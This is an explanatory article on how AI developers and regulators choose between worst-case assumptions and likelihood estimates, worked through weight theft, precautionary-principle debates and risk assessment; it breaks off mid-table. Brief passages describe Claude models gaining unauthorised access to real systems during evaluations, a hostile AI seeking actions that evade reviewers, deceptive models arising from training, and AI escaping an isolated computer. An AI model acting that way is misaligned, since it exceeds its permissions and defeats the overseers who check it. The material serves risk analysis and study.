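# Worst-case assumptions and likelihood estimates in deciding which AI failures to guard against

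## What it means to assume a failure or to estimate its chance

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), governments that regulate it and researchers who test it can all name more possible failures than they have the resources to guard against. They have two main ways of choosing which failures to address. In worst-case planning, people assume that a particular failure will happen and ask whether the harm would stay contained. In likelihood estimation, they judge how probable each failure is and how much harm it would do, and they spend where the expected harm is greatest. Both approaches were used in other fields before AI. Designers of codes have long assumed that an eavesdropper hears everything, and insurers have long priced fire policies by how often houses burn.

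The theft of a model's weights shows the difference, because it could do great harm and nobody knows how likely it is. A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone who has the finished file can run the model, given suitable computers and some knowledge of the model's layout. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, compares what the developer pays with what a thief would pay. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief would pay only for running the finished model, which cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words or so.

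Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's control. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, contrasts tricking a chatbot into a forbidden answer, which causes only a temporary lapse, with theft, which gives the thief a copy without any restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large panel of experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND did count one leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

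### The basic terms

A *failure mode* is a specific way that a system, its safeguards or its users can cause harm. "Weight theft" is a rather broad failure mode. RAND listed 38 ways an attacker could get at a model's weights, including unpatched software, bribed employees, tampered equipment from a supplier and an armed break-in. Patching software does not stop an attacker from bribing an employee, so for most purposes these are separate failure modes that lead to the same loss.

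*Severity* is how much harm a failure does if it happens. For stolen weights, it depends on what the model can do and who ends up with it. *Likelihood* is the chance that a failure happens in a stated period or number of uses, so two people who agree about an attack can quote very different likelihoods if they use different periods or numbers. RAND's experts scored the chance that a single operation would succeed, and RAND warned that the total chance rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

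Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, follow an international safety standard in defining risk by the probability and the severity of harm. The usual way to combine the two is to multiply them. *Expected loss* is likelihood times severity, summed over the failure modes:

expected loss = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *p* is the likelihood of each failure mode and *s* is its severity. A frequent nuisance and a rare catastrophe can contribute the same amount to the sum, so people who estimate likelihoods do not ignore improbable events. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. It is never zero, and somebody has to decide whether it is low enough.

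A *threat model* describes who or what could cause harm, by which route and with what resources. For example, a criminal gang might bribe an engineer to copy a model's weights. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its strongest models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published such a framework by March 2025, and that eleven of them included measures to secure weights. METR also wrote that the field had no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

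For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses both approaches in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. An argument of this kind is the core of a safety case. Its conclusion is about a change in likelihood, but some of the reasoning behind the policy assumes the worst case, as discussed below.

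### Five places where a worst-case assumption can enter

A *worst-case assumption* treats an uncertain bad event or condition as given, whatever its likelihood. A plan can make such an assumption in at least five separate places, and in each one the planner could estimate the likelihood instead.

| Place | Worst-case assumption | What an estimator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Someone will steal the weights | How likely is a theft this year? |
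| The model's ability | The model can do the dangerous task | How strong is the evidence that it can? |
| The adversary | The thief has the skill and money of a major state | Who would try, and with what resources? |
| The safeguard | A given defence will fail | How often does the defence hold? |
| The harm | The thief will do as much damage as the model allows | How much damage would the likely thieves do? |

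A failure usually happens in several steps, and a planner can assume that any one of them has already happened. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) makes the worst-case assumption that an attacker has already broken into the server that holds the weights, then estimates the attacker's success from there.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. OpenAI did not have to show that Astra had these capabilities before acting. Developers may have to reason this way more often as their tests become less informative. Axios also reported that Anthropic had become less confident that month in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

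For its most demanding threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers set security against the "strongest plausible threat actors" not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Planning for the strongest attacker is a worst-case approach, but applying "plausible" requires a judgement of likelihood, since somebody has to decide which attackers are too improbable to count. That judgement can go out of date quickly. In September 2026 CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) described how three researchers from a small Indian firm, Hacktron, had broken into OpenAI. Anyone rating attackers by the size of their organisation would have ranked them near the bottom.

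Security engineers assume the failure of safeguards as a matter of routine. The practice of defence in depth, which RAND built into its recommendations, means installing several layers of protection so that others remain if some give way. The engineer need not know which layer will fail, or how often. (The assumption does have a limit: an engineer who supposed that every layer failed at once would have no reason to build any of them.)

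Assumptions about harm are the easiest to overlook because they tend to appear within statements about severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review, quotes Google DeepMind's reasons for recommending very strong security for models that could automate AI research. DeepMind says a leak "could be catastrophic if there is no effective way of defending" against fast-improving AI in the hands of hostile actors. The word "if" introduces the assumption that no effective defense exists. In the quoted reasons, DeepMind accepts substantial drawbacks for innovation because of how bad a leak could be, but gives no figure for the chance of one.

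Most planners in practice assume some things and estimate others, as RAND did when it scored attack routes. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and asked experts to rate how feasible each route was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. The scores represent likelihoods, but only under conditions that RAND fixed first. It assumed that the attacker was the most capable member of the class, which is pessimistic. It also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with ordinary security, which is too pessimistic for a well-defended company but not pessimistic for a poorly defended one. If a route was a way to beat a particular defence, RAND assumed that defence was present. The scores are therefore estimates that depend on these assumptions, and should not be read as plain forecasts or as worst cases.

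In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the scheme from weights to the techniques behind them. They ask what protection an organisation would probably need to hold off an adversary of a given strength, and leave the organisation to decide whether that protection is worth its cost. They also say a company might reasonably protect its weights much more strongly than its techniques if it judges the weights to be at greater risk of attack. The company's estimate of risk then determines which assumed adversary it prepares for.

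### Three uses of "assume it happens"

The sentence "assume that someone steals the weights" can be used in three ways, each of which needs a different kind of support. It can state a *belief about the world*, that a theft will happen or very probably will. It can lay down a *rule for planning*, which is to prepare as if a theft were coming, whatever the chance of one. Or it can set a *condition for a test*, in which testers are given a copy of the weights to see what they can do with it.

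In his 2021 essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes expecting a bad outcome from planning for one. His example is the cryptographers who invented public-key encryption, who assumed that an eavesdropper could read every message. If someone had called this unrealistically pessimistic, they could have agreed that most messages have no eavesdropper. The assumption was a convenient way to set the problem, because a method that works under constant surveillance also works under less. Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with reducing the matter to two questions: when should one believe that things will go badly, and when should one focus on the cases in which they do?

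How to answer the objection that a worst-case assumption is far-fetched depends on whether the assumption is a belief or a planning rule. Someone who believes it has to defend it, either by pointing to an adversary who will search for the weak spot or by arguing that bad outcomes are common. Someone using it as a planning rule can accept the objection and still follow the rule. Suppose a security engineer says that the company should assume its weights have been stolen, and a colleague replies that no theft of weights has ever come to light. If the engineer was proposing a rule, the colleague hasn't yet disagreed with it. They may disagree about whether the preparations are worth the money, but they could argue at length about how often thefts happen without ever discussing that.

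Planning rules can still be criticised. Shlegeris keeps a pessimistic assumption only as long as it does not make the problem impossible to solve. Cost matters too, and weighing it means considering likelihood. A company that spends heavily on preparing for an event that almost never happens will gain little from it, and "it was only a planning assumption" is then a poor defence. Separating assumptions from estimates prevents disputes in which one side attacks a forecast the other never made, but people can still disagree about what the preparations are worth.

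Confusing a test condition with a belief produces a different error. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reviewed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, on purpose, and a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator let them reach the internet. Nobody can read off from these incidents how often a released Claude, with its safeguards on, would do the same. For that one would need a chain of probabilities:

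chance of harm by this route = chance that the safeguards fail × chance of harm, given that they have failed

A test with the safeguards off can help estimate only the second factor. The overall risk can still be small after an alarming result if the safeguards seldom fail, and a reassuring result is no evidence that they work. The incidents did directly show the failure of another safeguard, the isolation of the test environment, on which the evaluation depended.

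### Why the same list can come out in a different order

Ziosi and colleagues write that one purpose of risk management is to rank risk-reduction efforts so that resources go where they matter most. Whether a company assumes a failure or estimates its chance can affect that ranking. For example, a security chief at an AI company might have money for only one large project this year. She could protect the model's weights against theft, or she could act against distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, producing an imitation without access to the weights.

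Distillation certainly happens. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that the three US agencies warned in September 2026 that six AI firms based in China had used it on an industrial scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The chief may well put distillation first if she ranks failures by what has already happened, but theft probably comes first if she ranks them by the worst each could do, since the thief would hold the model itself and could run it without any safeguards. The two rankings can agree, because an estimator weighs severity as well as likelihood and will also put theft first if the harm is severe enough.

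The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that none have happened, because many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The estimate also depends on how theft is defined. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes to the weights, and anyone who uses that broad category will call the failure common, even though there is no confirmed public case of someone copying the weight file itself.

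Even if the chief decides to plan for the worst, what she should buy depends on which worst case she assumes. If she assumes that a highly skilled thief will try to steal the model, she may spend the whole budget on stronger locks. If she assumes that the theft will succeed, stronger locks have no value in her plan, and she spends the money on limiting what a thief could do with the model afterwards.

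## The case for assuming that the failure happens

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that researchers should prepare for failures nobody has yet confirmed, because some losses are permanent. The paper is about AI alignment, the work of keeping the goals and behaviour of very capable systems acceptable to people. If a single failure could be catastrophic, Navaie argues, researchers should focus on the 0.1 per cent of cases in which a system fails, even though most AI researchers judge a system by its average performance and would be pleased with a success rate of 99.9 per cent. Researchers cannot repeat a catastrophe to measure how often it happens, nor undo it afterwards, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Navaie therefore wants them to examine every safety claim as though it were false.

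That argument supports strictness, but the chief can't use it to decide which bad event to assume. There are several reasons for assuming one.

### Six reasons for expecting or planning for the worst

Buck Shlegeris wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* because he thought that researchers were conflating different reasons for assuming that something will go as badly as it could. He lists six of these reasons and says that he had conflated them himself until shortly before writing.

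An attacker may be *optimising against* the planner, which means searching for whatever will defeat the defence. Suppose ten clever people check every action a hostile AI proposes. Most of the actions open to the AI are harmless, but this gives little protection, because the AI does not choose among them at random. If some harmful action would slip past the reviewers, Shlegeris expects the AI to find it. The planner may therefore assume that a capable attacker will find any weakness within reach, and will look again after she repairs the first one. She cannot take for granted that such a weakness exists or that this attacker is good enough to find it, and a sceptic can contest either point.

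Another reason is that *most of the possible outcomes may be bad*, even though nobody is looking for the bad ones. Many different models could earn the same score in training. Shlegeris cites an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that training has more ways to arrive at a model that deceives its developers than at one that reliably shares their aims. If so, developers will probably end up with a bad model. But the risk depends on the proportion of bad models, and Shlegeris notes that if half of the models that training might produce were safe, the chance of survival would be a half. He had caught himself confusing this case with the previous one. Closing nine holes out of ten may achieve almost nothing against a determined adversary, whereas making bad models ten times rarer cuts the risk roughly tenfold when nobody is looking for them. So if most possible outcomes are bad, that supports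 a gloomy estimate but gives no reason to treat the worst outcome as certain.

The cryptographer's assumption that someone is always listening illustrates *generality*. A cipher that withstands constant surveillance also withstands occasional surveillance, so its designer does not need to estimate how often anyone listens. A method that is safe only when nobody listens lacks this generality, because it fails whenever somebody does. If the designer finds no solution, she still learns that people will have to keep eavesdroppers off the line by other means.

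A worst-case assumption has limited generality, because the case is the worst only among those the planner thought to compare. A cipher that defeats an eavesdropper who reads every message but changes none may fail against an intruder who can also alter them. Similarly, a company that can contain the harm even when a thief holds the model's complete weights need not know whether the thief bribed an engineer or broke into a server. But that preparation does nothing about a paying customer who misuses the model through the ordinary product.

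Some researchers organise their work around finding methods that hold up in every plausible case. In *My research methodology*, a 2021 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes alternating between thinking of a way to train an AI and looking for a plausible story in which the resulting system deceives its makers and resists correction. He rejects the method if he finds one such story, even if he does not know whether or when its events would occur. He finds this faster than experiment, since it is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to work out how it behaves in practice. Christiano put the chance of finding a method that survives at between 25 and 50 per cent, which he thought high enough to justify the attempt. He also expected that there would eventually be far more practical work than theory. His procedure gives him a reason to keep looking for better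 methods, but it does not show that any particular story will happen.

Another reason on the list is *marginal impact*: effort may do the most good in cases somewhat worse than one expects. This applies only to people who think disaster is less likely than not, and it guides the choice of what to work on. The *planning fallacy*, a reason Shlegeris credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is the tendency to be too optimistic about one's own plans. It justifies making an estimate more pessimistic by about as much as similar plans have fallen short in the past, but assuming total failure would be an overcorrection.

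Mary Phuong asks when to believe that things will go badly and when to aim effort at the cases in which they do. Most of the reasons on this list bear on one of these two questions. An adversary, a set of mostly bad possible outcomes and a habit of optimism are reasons to believe that things will go badly. Generality and marginal impact are reasons to aim effort at the bad cases, and someone who expects everything to turn out well can still accept them.

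### A hundred failures at one in a thousand

One reason, which Shlegeris calls "Murphyjitsu", falls on both sides of Phuong's division. His example is a terrorist who joins the workers labelling an AI's training data and poisons the data. He does not think this is likely, but he guesses that there are perhaps a hundred stories about as plausible, and a good outcome may require that none of them happens.

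Suppose that each of the hundred has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, and that they are independent, so that one failure makes the others neither more nor less likely. By the same formula as for repeated attacks, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 per cent. A committee that took the stories one at a time, and dismissed each as a one-in-a-thousand fancy, would have dismissed a risk of nearly one in ten. The same sum explains why the problem is awkward to work on. Eliminating one of the hundred failures brings the total down only to 9.4 per cent, so no single repair looks worth the trouble, whereas eliminating fifty brings it down to 4.9 per cent. Shlegeris concludes that stamping out these failures is probably worth some people's time, which is a fairly modest claim. The sum does not show that any one of the hundred deserves a large budget.

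The figure also assumes that the failures are independent. The chance of at least one would be 0.1 per cent if all hundred had one shared cause and always happened together, and 10 per cent if no two could happen together. The 9.5 per cent is therefore near the top of the possible range. Shared causes lower the chance of at least one failure, but they also make failures happen in groups. Because failures can share causes, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to human extinction or collapse, warns against multiplying the chances of avoiding each disaster to get the chance of avoiding them all.

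For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over several anonymous rounds, in which the experts saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. Even assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic precautions, the experts gave each risk a more than 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the risks were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 71 per cent. But the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the overlap were complete, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no greater than that of the most likely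 single risk.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Philosophers have a formal rule for guarding against the worst, called *maximin*. People who follow it choose the option whose worst outcome is best. They need only rank the outcomes and can ignore probabilities. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of what can be lost by ignoring them. The numbers measure how good each outcome is.

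| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 |

Maximin selects A, because A's worst outcome is 6 and B's is 5. If Scenario 1 were 99 per cent likely, B would be worth 14.9 on average and A 6.99, and maximin would still select A. Hardly anyone defends the rule without restrictions.

Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, defended the precautionary principle by restricting when it applies. One common version of the principle says that people should take precautions against a threatened harm even before scientists have fully established its causes. Critics had called the principle vacuous, extreme and irrational. Gardiner replied that it has a sound core, which applies under three conditions taken from John Rawls's account of when maximin is reasonable. The conditions are that the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, that some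 of the possible outcomes are unacceptable, and that the people deciding care little for what they might gain by taking the risk. He gives buying insurance as an everyday example.

Gardiner thought that climate change qualified. The chances of serious damage were either high or unknown, some of the possible damage was catastrophic, and stabilising emissions would cost about 2 per cent of world production. To show how small that cost is, he quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who said that Americans who paid it would see their income double by 2062 instead of 2060.

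Gardiner's condition about probabilities requires only that people have good reason to doubt them, and some AI risks meet it while others do not. Loss of control meets it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found too little evidence to determine reliably whether and how today's capabilities would grow into a risk of losing control of AI systems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, adds that for catastrophic risks people often dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers to put into them. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts give dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations carry on as they are, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4. But Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of belief and not as calibrated frequencies. Failures that happen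 every week, such as a chatbot inventing a legal citation, do not meet the condition, because people can count them.

The worst outcomes are plainly unacceptable, but maximin also requires that the cautious option have an acceptable worst outcome, a condition people tend to overlook. If one developer holds back and a less careful rival builds the same system anyway, the worst case may be just as bad, and maximin then gives no reason to prefer restraint. The condition is easier to meet for a government that can bind every developer in its territory, or for a company choosing how to protect something only it has, such as its own weights.

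Whether there is little to lose depends almost entirely on the precaution. Storing a model's weights on fewer machines is somewhat inconvenient for a company, but not building advanced AI at all would mean giving up possible gains in medicine, public services and the management of scarce resources, as Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out. She also notes that the precautionary principle does not specify whether to judge a single release or a whole series of releases. One more release of a slightly better model adds very little risk and brings obvious benefits, so the principle seems to favour going ahead. The whole series may carry enough risk to call for caution, but a developer who judges only single releases will never reach the point of stopping.

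A defender can answer that some losses are so bad that no gain makes up for them, so the size of the benefits hardly matters. That is a moral claim, and the mathematics of maximin will not persuade someone who rejects it. Philosophers also disagree about whether Gardiner found the core of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a mixture of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions better than his single rule does. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends earlier impossibility results against precautionary rules to decisions without probabilities, where defenders had thought the precautionary principle applied best.

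*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for deciding pessimistically. Some people do so because they cannot put precise probabilities on the possible outcomes, while others give extra weight to the worst outcomes even when they can. Better estimates of AI risk would weaken the first reason but not the second.

### When the argument for a tiny risk may be wrong

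Sometimes experts do offer a probability, and it is reassuringly small. The trouble is that experts make mistakes, and the chance of a mistake can be far larger than the risk they have calculated. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the experts' argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

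A risk report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is correct. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that the reasoning has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million. The original one in a billion adds almost nothing to this, so the overall risk is about a thousand times what the report stated.

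Probably more than one argument in a thousand is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

Their main examples come from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might create a strange form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists used an argument of about thirty steps to put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the physicists' limit on the risk. The argument did contain an error. The physicists had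 reasoned from the survival of planets and stars under natural bombardment, without allowing for the fact that nobody would be alive to observe Earth's destruction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the published number had been unreliable even though the collider was not dangerous.

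Physicists have since given much smaller estimates. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano of the European laboratory CERN told an Oxford conference that the probability of its Large Hadron Collider causing a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. If the argument behind such an estimate is correct, it practically rules out the disaster, so almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

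Doubt about an argument matters most when the stated risk is close to zero, because there is practically no room below that figure and the doubt can only push it up. For moderate probabilities, errors could just as well have made the risk look too large, and Ord and colleagues accept that the correction then hardly matters. It might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent. The formula therefore has little bearing on the expert survey, with its estimates of 5 to 20 per cent, but it bears heavily on a developer's argument that a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Before accepting that figure, an outsider would want to know how often arguments of that type have turned out to be wrong.

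*Probing the Improbable* supports worst-case planning only up to a point. The formula yields another estimate, and Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea how to set one of its terms, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. They also warn that choosing pessimistic inputs is not enough, because even the most extreme values will give a wrong answer if the model is wrong. A second argument that does not depend on the first does help. Physicists defending the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black hole it made would evaporate. They then applied a worst-case assumption to their own reasoning by supposing that this argument was wrong, and argued separately that the long lives of certain dense stars ruled out fast-growing black holes.

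### How far-fetched a failure may be

A common objection to these arguments is that anyone can imagine a disaster, and that a rule against whatever might end badly would forbid everything. Philosophers who write about precaution rarely dispute this. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, reports that all scholars seem to agree that a threat must be realistic before it justifies any precaution. Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". Gardiner made it an explicit fourth condition in a later version of his account.

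Many defenders of precaution hold that the worse a harm would be, the less evidence people need before acting. Hopster applies this rule only to threats that have first met a minimum standard of plausibility, because otherwise a sufficiently horrible story could justify action with no evidence at all. The fear that 5G telephone networks damage people's health has no credible scientific basis, so it fails this standard, and Hopster gives no weight to the enormous harm that believers describe.

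Others would assume a failure only if it has a plausible mechanism. Critics told Ord and colleagues that their reasoning would prohibit dropping a pencil, because nobody can rule out that doing so would destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two imaginary risks cancel. By contrast, RAND has described 38 routes to stealing a model's weights, and nobody has proposed a way in which protecting the weights would make theft equally likely.

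Alignment researchers accept stranger failure stories, but they also set limits. Christiano discards a story once it contradicts a clear fact about the world. In one of his stories, an AI predicted events by simulating physics in fine detail, including the computer it was running on. He rejected this version because no computer can run a detailed simulation of itself, then found that a more realistic version still worked. Shlegeris gives less weight than Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, to the possibility that a system still in training discovers new physics and uses it to escape from a computer with no network connection.

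A related worry, called "Pascal's mugging", is that if the stakes are large enough, even a ridiculous threat with a minute probability seems to deserve attention. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that greater stakes lower the bar for taking a risk seriously, replies that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good reply, but anyone who uses expert estimates to show that a disaster is realistic cannot then dismiss such estimates as worthless.

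The consistent position is that rough judgements can separate realistic threats from absurd ones even when they are too rough for finer distinctions. Hopster points out that if nobody can calculate the chance of a harm, it is unclear on what grounds anyone can call it a real possibility. For stolen weights the grounds are good enough, since there are known attackers with known methods and an obvious motive. But a company may face a hundred threats that are all realistic in this sense, and the plausibility test does not help it decide which to guard against first.

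## The case for estimating how likely each failure is

A company with a hundred realistic threats, and the money to deal with five of them, needs to rank them. It can't rank them by whether they could happen, because all hundred could. Severity helps a little, but many threats are about equally bad, because all 38 of RAND's routes, for example, end with somebody else holding the model. People who favour estimation conclude that the company has to judge how likely each threat is, even if only roughly.

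Suppose two failures would each do $1 billion of damage, and the company can halve the chance of either one for $1 million. The first has a 1 per cent chance of happening this year and the second a 0.01 per cent chance. Halving the first prevents $5 million of expected loss, while halving the second prevents $50,000, so only the first project is worth its price. A planner who looked only at the worst outcome would have no reason to prefer the first project, because both failures would do the same damage.

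If she funds the second project and not the first, she acts as if the second failure were at least as likely, even if she never writes down a number. Estimators prefer to write the number down so that colleagues can dispute it. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, contrasts numerical results with qualitative ones, in which analysts call a risk "small" or bigger than some other risk. "Small" may mean 1 per cent to one colleague and one in a million to another, so they can agree on the word without noticing that they disagree about the risk.

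### Schneier and Sunstein on planning for the worst

In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) objects to imagining the worst possible outcome and acting as if it were certain. People who do this count an action's possible harms and leave out its possible benefits. They expect whoever proposes the action to prove that disaster is impossible, which nobody can do. The same reasoning supports opposite conclusions. A nuclear plant might melt down, but without it a country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy. Planes might crash if they fly near volcanic ash, but grounding them might keep donated organs from reaching patients in time. Schneier adds that ignorance strengthens these arguments, because people fill gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine.

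*Nightmare Scenario* (Evans, 2012) gives the "1% doctrine" as one of the clearest examples of worst-case thinking. As US vice president, Dick Cheney reportedly held that the government should respond to some terrorist threats as though they were certain, even if the chance of them was only 1 per cent. This rule gives a 1 per cent threat a hundred times the weight its likelihood justifies, and treats it the same as a threat that is 90 per cent likely.

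These criticisms don't apply to every worst-case assumption. A cryptographer can assume that someone is always eavesdropping without claiming that this is true, and acting on the assumption may take very few resources. Schneier's argument is stronger when precautions take a lot of resources. His default rule, that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it, gives little guidance on AI because releasing a new model and requiring a new safeguard are both changes.

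The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) develops the point about opposite conclusions in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, which let regulators act before they have decisive evidence of harm, but he attacks the strong version, which requires them to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even on speculative evidence and at high cost. His main objection is that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks and it forbids both.

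Sunstein's examples are mostly medical and environmental. Long testing of a new drug protects patients from its side effects, but other patients may die while they wait for it. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. When the US government considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the new limit might have saved anywhere from five lives a year to more than a hundred, at a cost of over $200 million a year. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the cost would close some local water companies and drive their customers to private wells, where the water contained even more arsenic. Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook all but one of the risks. He attributes this partly to "probability neglect", in which people focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget to ask how likely it is.

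AI safeguards have side effects too. A filter that blocks questions about software flaws hinders attackers, but it also hinders the engineers who need to repair the flaws. Delaying a model for further testing also delays whatever good it would do, so the strong principle would forbid the delay as well as the release.

Defenders of precaution can reply that they mean it only for catastrophes. Most side effects of safeguards are not catastrophic, so they would no longer count against a safeguard, and the paralysis would end. Sunstein has partly accepted this view. According to a review in the magazine America, he proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that keeps precaution for potentially catastrophic harms. In the earlier article, he had written that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths would justify spending a lot of money, although the expected loss is a single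 death.

The reply works when only one option risks a catastrophe, as when a company is deciding whether to store its weights on fewer machines. When both options do, somebody has to compare the chances. For example, if a careful developer pauses and a reckless one gets ahead, the pause may lower one catastrophic risk and raise another. The reply also doesn't help a company that finds forty potential catastrophes among its hundred threats.

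The word "potentially" also has to exclude some failures. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand distinguish the worst-case accident, the most harmful one physically possible regardless of likelihood, from the worst *credible* accident, the most harmful one people can reasonably believe in. Planners who prepare for the worst credible accident have already made a rough estimate of likelihood. Limiting precautions to catastrophes gives a company a defensible reason to act on some threats before it has good likelihood estimates, but no way to divide a budget among them.

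### Kaplan and Garrick's three questions

*Probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) is the standard way to make such estimates for complex systems. Analysts break each possible accident into a chain of events and give every step a probability. They usually start from three questions that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, set out: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a triplet for each scenario, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

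R = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}

Here *s* is the scenario, *p* its likelihood and *x* the damage it would do.

Kaplan and Garrick think it is misleading to define risk as expected loss. A one-in-ten chance of 10 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both have an expected loss of one death, but few governments would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to draw a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. Expected loss is the average of that curve's distribution and is convenient for ranking, but a planner who keeps only the average can't distinguish likely small losses from unlikely large ones.

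They also answer the common complaint that there is too little data to use probabilities. They use *frequency* for how often something happens in repeated trials, and *probability* for a person's degree of confidence. For example, someone might be as confident that a horse will win tomorrow as that a coupon drawn blindly from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 will be numbered 632 or lower. That person gives the horse a probability of 0.632, even though the race will happen only once. People without enough data to count frequencies can therefore still state a probability, but this doesn't show that their number is any good.

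### A worked example: stolen weights

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) on reactors since the 1970s. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the method. Analysts first name the outcome they want to prevent, which for a reactor is damage to the fuel in its core. They list the *initiating events* that could lead to it, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each one happens. Then they work out which further failures would have to follow each event to produce the outcome, multiply the probabilities along each sequence, and add the results for sequences that end in the same way.

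An *event tree* starts with one initiating event and moves forwards in time, branching wherever a safeguard either works or fails. The table follows the worst branch for the theft of model weights at an imaginary company, and all the figures are invented.

| Step | Assumed figure | Events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a serious attempt to steal the weights | 20 a year | 20 |
| The attacker gets into the company's network | 5% of attempts | 1 |
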